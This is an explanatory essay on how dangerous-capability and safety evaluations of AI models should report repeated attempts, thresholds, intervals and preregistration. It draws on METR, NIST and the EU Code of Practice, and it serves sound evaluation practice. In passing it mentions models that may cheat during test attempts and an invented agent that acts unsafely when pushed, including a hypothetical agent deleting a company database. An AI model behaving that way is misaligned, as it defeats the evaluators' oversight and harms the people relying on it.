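People who agree that dangerous-capability tests should err on the side of caution can still disagree about how. Some would have evaluators report their most accurate estimate and leave decision-makers to set a low threshold. Others would build the caution into the measure, for example by counting a single success in many attempts as showing the capability.

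The case for reporting a plain estimate is that people who want different margins of safety can all use it. A bank and a government, for example, may want different margins, and each can add its own but can't easily remove one that somebody else has already included. A plain estimate also avoids compounding pessimistic assumptions, which Nichols and Zeckhauser objected to. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety chapter appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, puts some of the caution in the decision instead of the estimate. Developers that sign the Code must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for the possibility that testing brought out less than the model can do.

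This works only if the person making the decision adds the margin. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives reasons to doubt that this happens, at least for reports up to mid-2025. OpenAI argued that its models weren't dangerous because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not state what score would have been too high. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores on one of its biology tests were already so high that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on that test, without mentioning the earlier judgement. If nobody explains the threshold, readers will probably be reassured by a low score, and a cautious measure at least makes a low score harder to get.

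Who chooses the measure and the threshold matters a lot. A developer usually picks both, and a low danger score lets it release sooner and spend less on protection. An outside tester may be tempted to overstate the danger, since people will blame it for a danger it missed but needless restrictions don't hurt it. Forcing a cautious measure on a developer achieves little if the developer can move the threshold in response. For example, raising the pass@10 threshold from 50% to 90% on a single task triples the per-attempt success rate a model needs to reach it, from 6.7% to 20.6%.

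On a single task, a threshold for pass@10 can be equivalent to one for the mean, since a pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a mean of 6.7%. Across several tasks, there isn't always an equivalent threshold, because models with the same mean can differ widely in pass@10.

When attackers really have ten attempts, both sides should want pass@10, because it estimates their chance of success without any added margin. They still disagree about the extra margin for weak elicitation, future tools and other unknowns. I would include that margin in the decision, where outsiders can see how large it is, but only if the company publishes the threshold and its reasons before the results come in.

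### Reporting a curve instead of a point

An evaluator can avoid some of the argument over which summary to report by publishing the number of events on each task, so that readers can work out the summary they need. In an invented evaluation with 40 tasks and ten attempts at each, the feared event, such as a break-in or an unsafe act, never happens on 24 tasks, happens once on eight, five times on four, and every time on the other four. That makes 68 events in 400 attempts, or 17%. From the same counts, the formulas for pass@k and pass^k estimate the chance of at least one event in k attempts and the chance of an event in all k, for any k up to ten.

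| Attempts per task | Event happens at least once | Event happens every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 22% | 12% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |

The chance of at least one event is still rising at ten attempts, mostly because of the eight tasks on which the event happened once. An attacker with 20 attempts would probably do better, but the data can't show by how much. The number of events on each task is therefore worth publishing along with the curve. These counts take up little space, and they show whether the developer has a few serious problems to fix or many small ones.

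The figures also need intervals, and the right interval depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If the evaluator wants to generalise to similar tasks, the sample size is 40 tasks, not 400 attempts, because ten attempts at one task mostly show how the model does on that task. The 95% confidence interval around the 17% then runs from about 7% to 27%. If the question is only how the model would do on these same 40 tasks, the interval is narrower, from about 15% to 19%, because the choice of tasks no longer adds uncertainty. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gives an interval of about 13% to 21%, which is too narrow for generalising to similar tasks and too wide for these 40.

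NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows the same difference with real models and a set of difficult science questions. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting intervals are valid for performance on similar questions but wider than necessary for performance on the fixed set.

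Tasks can resemble each other too. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. METR calculates its intervals by drawing families at random from the data, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). It repeats the analysis on each sample and takes the spread of the results. It also gives each task in a large family less weight, so that a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families.

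None of these intervals accounts for runs that the evaluator made but didn't report, and leaving out runs is how a lucky best run gets published. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends labelling every log as debugging, development or final test. It also recommends preregistration, which means settling the experiments and a draft report before the tester gets access to the model.

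The same guidance warns evaluators not to choose prompts and settings on the tasks they use for the final score, because this can inflate the result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though a large set of tasks doesn't need such a large share for tuning. This split can leave few tasks to report. If the invented evaluation used only ten of its 40 tasks for the final test, its interval for similar tasks would be about twice as wide.

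### What this costs, and when one number is needed

Running agents repeatedly takes a lot of compute. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, an average attempt at repairing software used about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls. At that rate, one run of 500 tasks needs more than 200 million tokens, and ten runs need over two billion. The researchers also complain that papers rarely state how many runs they made, though reporting that number would take no extra compute.

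People's time can limit the number of attempts more than computing does. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation with six attempts per task involves about 1,000 attempts, which in theory should take a day. It typically takes one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review attempts in which the model may have cheated. Doubling the number of attempts would give the reviewers more to check.

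A rule that triggers an action needs a single number, even when the report gives a full curve. Developers that sign the EU Code must define measurable levels of risk, and someone has to decide whether a model has reached one. They can use one point on the curve for this, as long as they pick it beforehand. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at every task, its pass@5 is 41% and its pass@10 is 65%. A developer with a threshold of 50% could therefore place the model above or below it by choosing k after seeing the results.

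In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for researchers to set attempt budgets in advance and report results at those budgets. They applied a similar standard in their own review, recording each attack's target model, grader, attacker access and attempt budget. Where a paper omitted any of these, they kept only a narrower claim in words. They did not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence if the budget or grader was unclear. Such gaps are common. One review they cite found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

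A developer who fixes k in advance can still set it too low. The developer should also give a reason for the choice, such as what an attempt costs or how soon monitoring would catch the attacker, so that others can debate whether the reason is good.

### Fixing the reliability and reporting the difficulty

An evaluator can also turn the question round, by fixing the success rate and reporting how difficult a task the model can do at that rate. METR does this with its time horizons. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. For each model it then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

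1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half of the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds with some other probability p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who hands over a day's work without checking it. The choice of success rate has much less effect on the growth over time, since METR finds very similar trends at both.

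METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, which roughly fits the Opus 4.6 figures, the formula gives a horizon of about 18 minutes at 90% and 20 seconds at 99%. A figure like 20 seconds reflects the assumed shape of the curve and a few odd failures at easy tasks more than the model's ability.

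Unexpected failures on short tasks already affect the published horizons. METR tried changing the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because without those failures the best-fitting curve was much steeper and dropped sooner. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

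The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

A time horizon also doesn't show how consistent a model is, because it is still an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded at least once on about two-thirds of the tasks and every time on about one-third.

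*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to requiring the same reliability from models on long tasks as on short ones, and proposes comparing them with the reliability that people achieve. This makes sense for estimating when AI could replace a human worker, since people presumably fail more often at long tasks too. The comparison is less relevant to a safety threshold, because an attack that succeeds half of the time can still do harm even if a human expert would fail as often.

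### What the official texts ask for

The EU Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models.

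Under the Code, evaluations in a full risk assessment must have internal validity, meaning that the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. Developers may show this with, for example, large enough samples, measurements of statistical significance and power, and repeated evaluations "under different conditions and in different environments". Varying the conditions differs from repeating attempts with the same set-up. Testing teams must have enough computing power for re-runs. The chapter doesn't specify how many attempts to run or whether to report the mean, pass@k or pass^k.

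The Code's demands on elicitation are stronger. It requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk of underestimating the model, and to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse it. The text doesn't mention attempts, but if those people could make 50, it seems reasonable to read the second requirement as a reason to test with 50. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' reports with this part of the Code, counts pass@5 results as an example of adapting how much computation a model uses during a test.

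Developers must send the EU's AI Office all relevant results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and an account of how they ran and scored it and elicited the model's abilities. Five samples may help the Office understand the evaluation, but they would usually miss a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts. Where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, developers also publish a summary, but it may describe the results only at a high level.

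The American guidance is also voluntary, and covers automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several relevant passages. The draft notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". It treats the number of attempts per task as a choice between lower cost and lower uncertainty, and distinguishes variation between a model's answers from variation due to the choice of tasks. It also advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as totals.

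The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found that consistency and other aspects of reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They also ask for the distribution of failure severity, because an agent that rarely fails but deletes a company's database when it does may be worse than one that often gets the formatting wrong. Pass@k and pass^k can't show this difference unless the evaluator counts severe failures separately.

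The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance in July 2026 that builds on NIST's draft. It recommends several attempts per task, standard errors or intervals with the results, and a clear statement of how the evaluator combined the attempts. It suggests the mean for typical performance and "worst-case statistics" for risk assessment. In a test of dangerous capability, the worst case has to mean the model's best performance, not its lowest score. The guidance doesn't cover tests of refusals and other safeguards, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it excludes most safety-behaviour evaluations. It also doesn't cover tests of agents, though many of its recommendations apply to them.

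### The same results reported twice

The invented evaluation with 40 tasks can serve as an example of both kinds of report. Suppose first that it tested whether a model could break into 40 computer systems. A good report might read as follows:

> The model broke into 30% of the 40 systems within five attempts (95% interval for similar systems: 17% to 42%). It succeeded in 17% of single attempts (7% to 27%). The evaluators chose five attempts before testing because they expect defenders to lock out an attacker after about five failures. They made ten attempts per system to get a better estimate, and the results include all 400 attempts. The model broke into four systems every time, four in half of the attempts, eight once and 24 never. Ten failures on a system are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26% there. The evaluators turned off the model's refusals, and used 120 other systems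 to choose its tools and prompts. A person checked all 68 successes. The company had promised stronger protections unless the upper end of the five-attempt interval was below 25%. It is 42%, so the protections apply.

The company is estimating what an attacker could do, and it uses the upper end of the interval to be cautious. If it had compared the 17% for single attempts with the 25% threshold, the model would have seemed safe.

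Now suppose that the same counts are unsafe acts by an agent in 40 office scenarios, in which a persistent user pushes the agent to break the rules:

> The agent acted safely in all ten attempts on 60% of the scenarios (95% interval for similar scenarios: 45% to 75%), and in 83% of individual attempts (73% to 93%). The evaluators chose ten attempts before testing, because the company's monitoring usually stops a user by then. The results include all 400 attempts. The agent acted unsafely in all ten attempts on four scenarios, in five attempts on each of another four, and in one attempt on each of eight more. The agent used the same instructions, tools and safeguards as the product. People checked all 68 unsafe acts and a random sample of the attempts graded safe. They rated nine of the 68 as severe, all from two scenarios about payments. The company had promised not to release the agent unless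 the lower end of the ten-attempt interval was at least 90%. The lower end is 45%, so the company will not release the agent. The evaluators deliberately picked difficult scenarios, so the 17% rate of unsafe acts does not predict how often the agent would misbehave in ordinary use.
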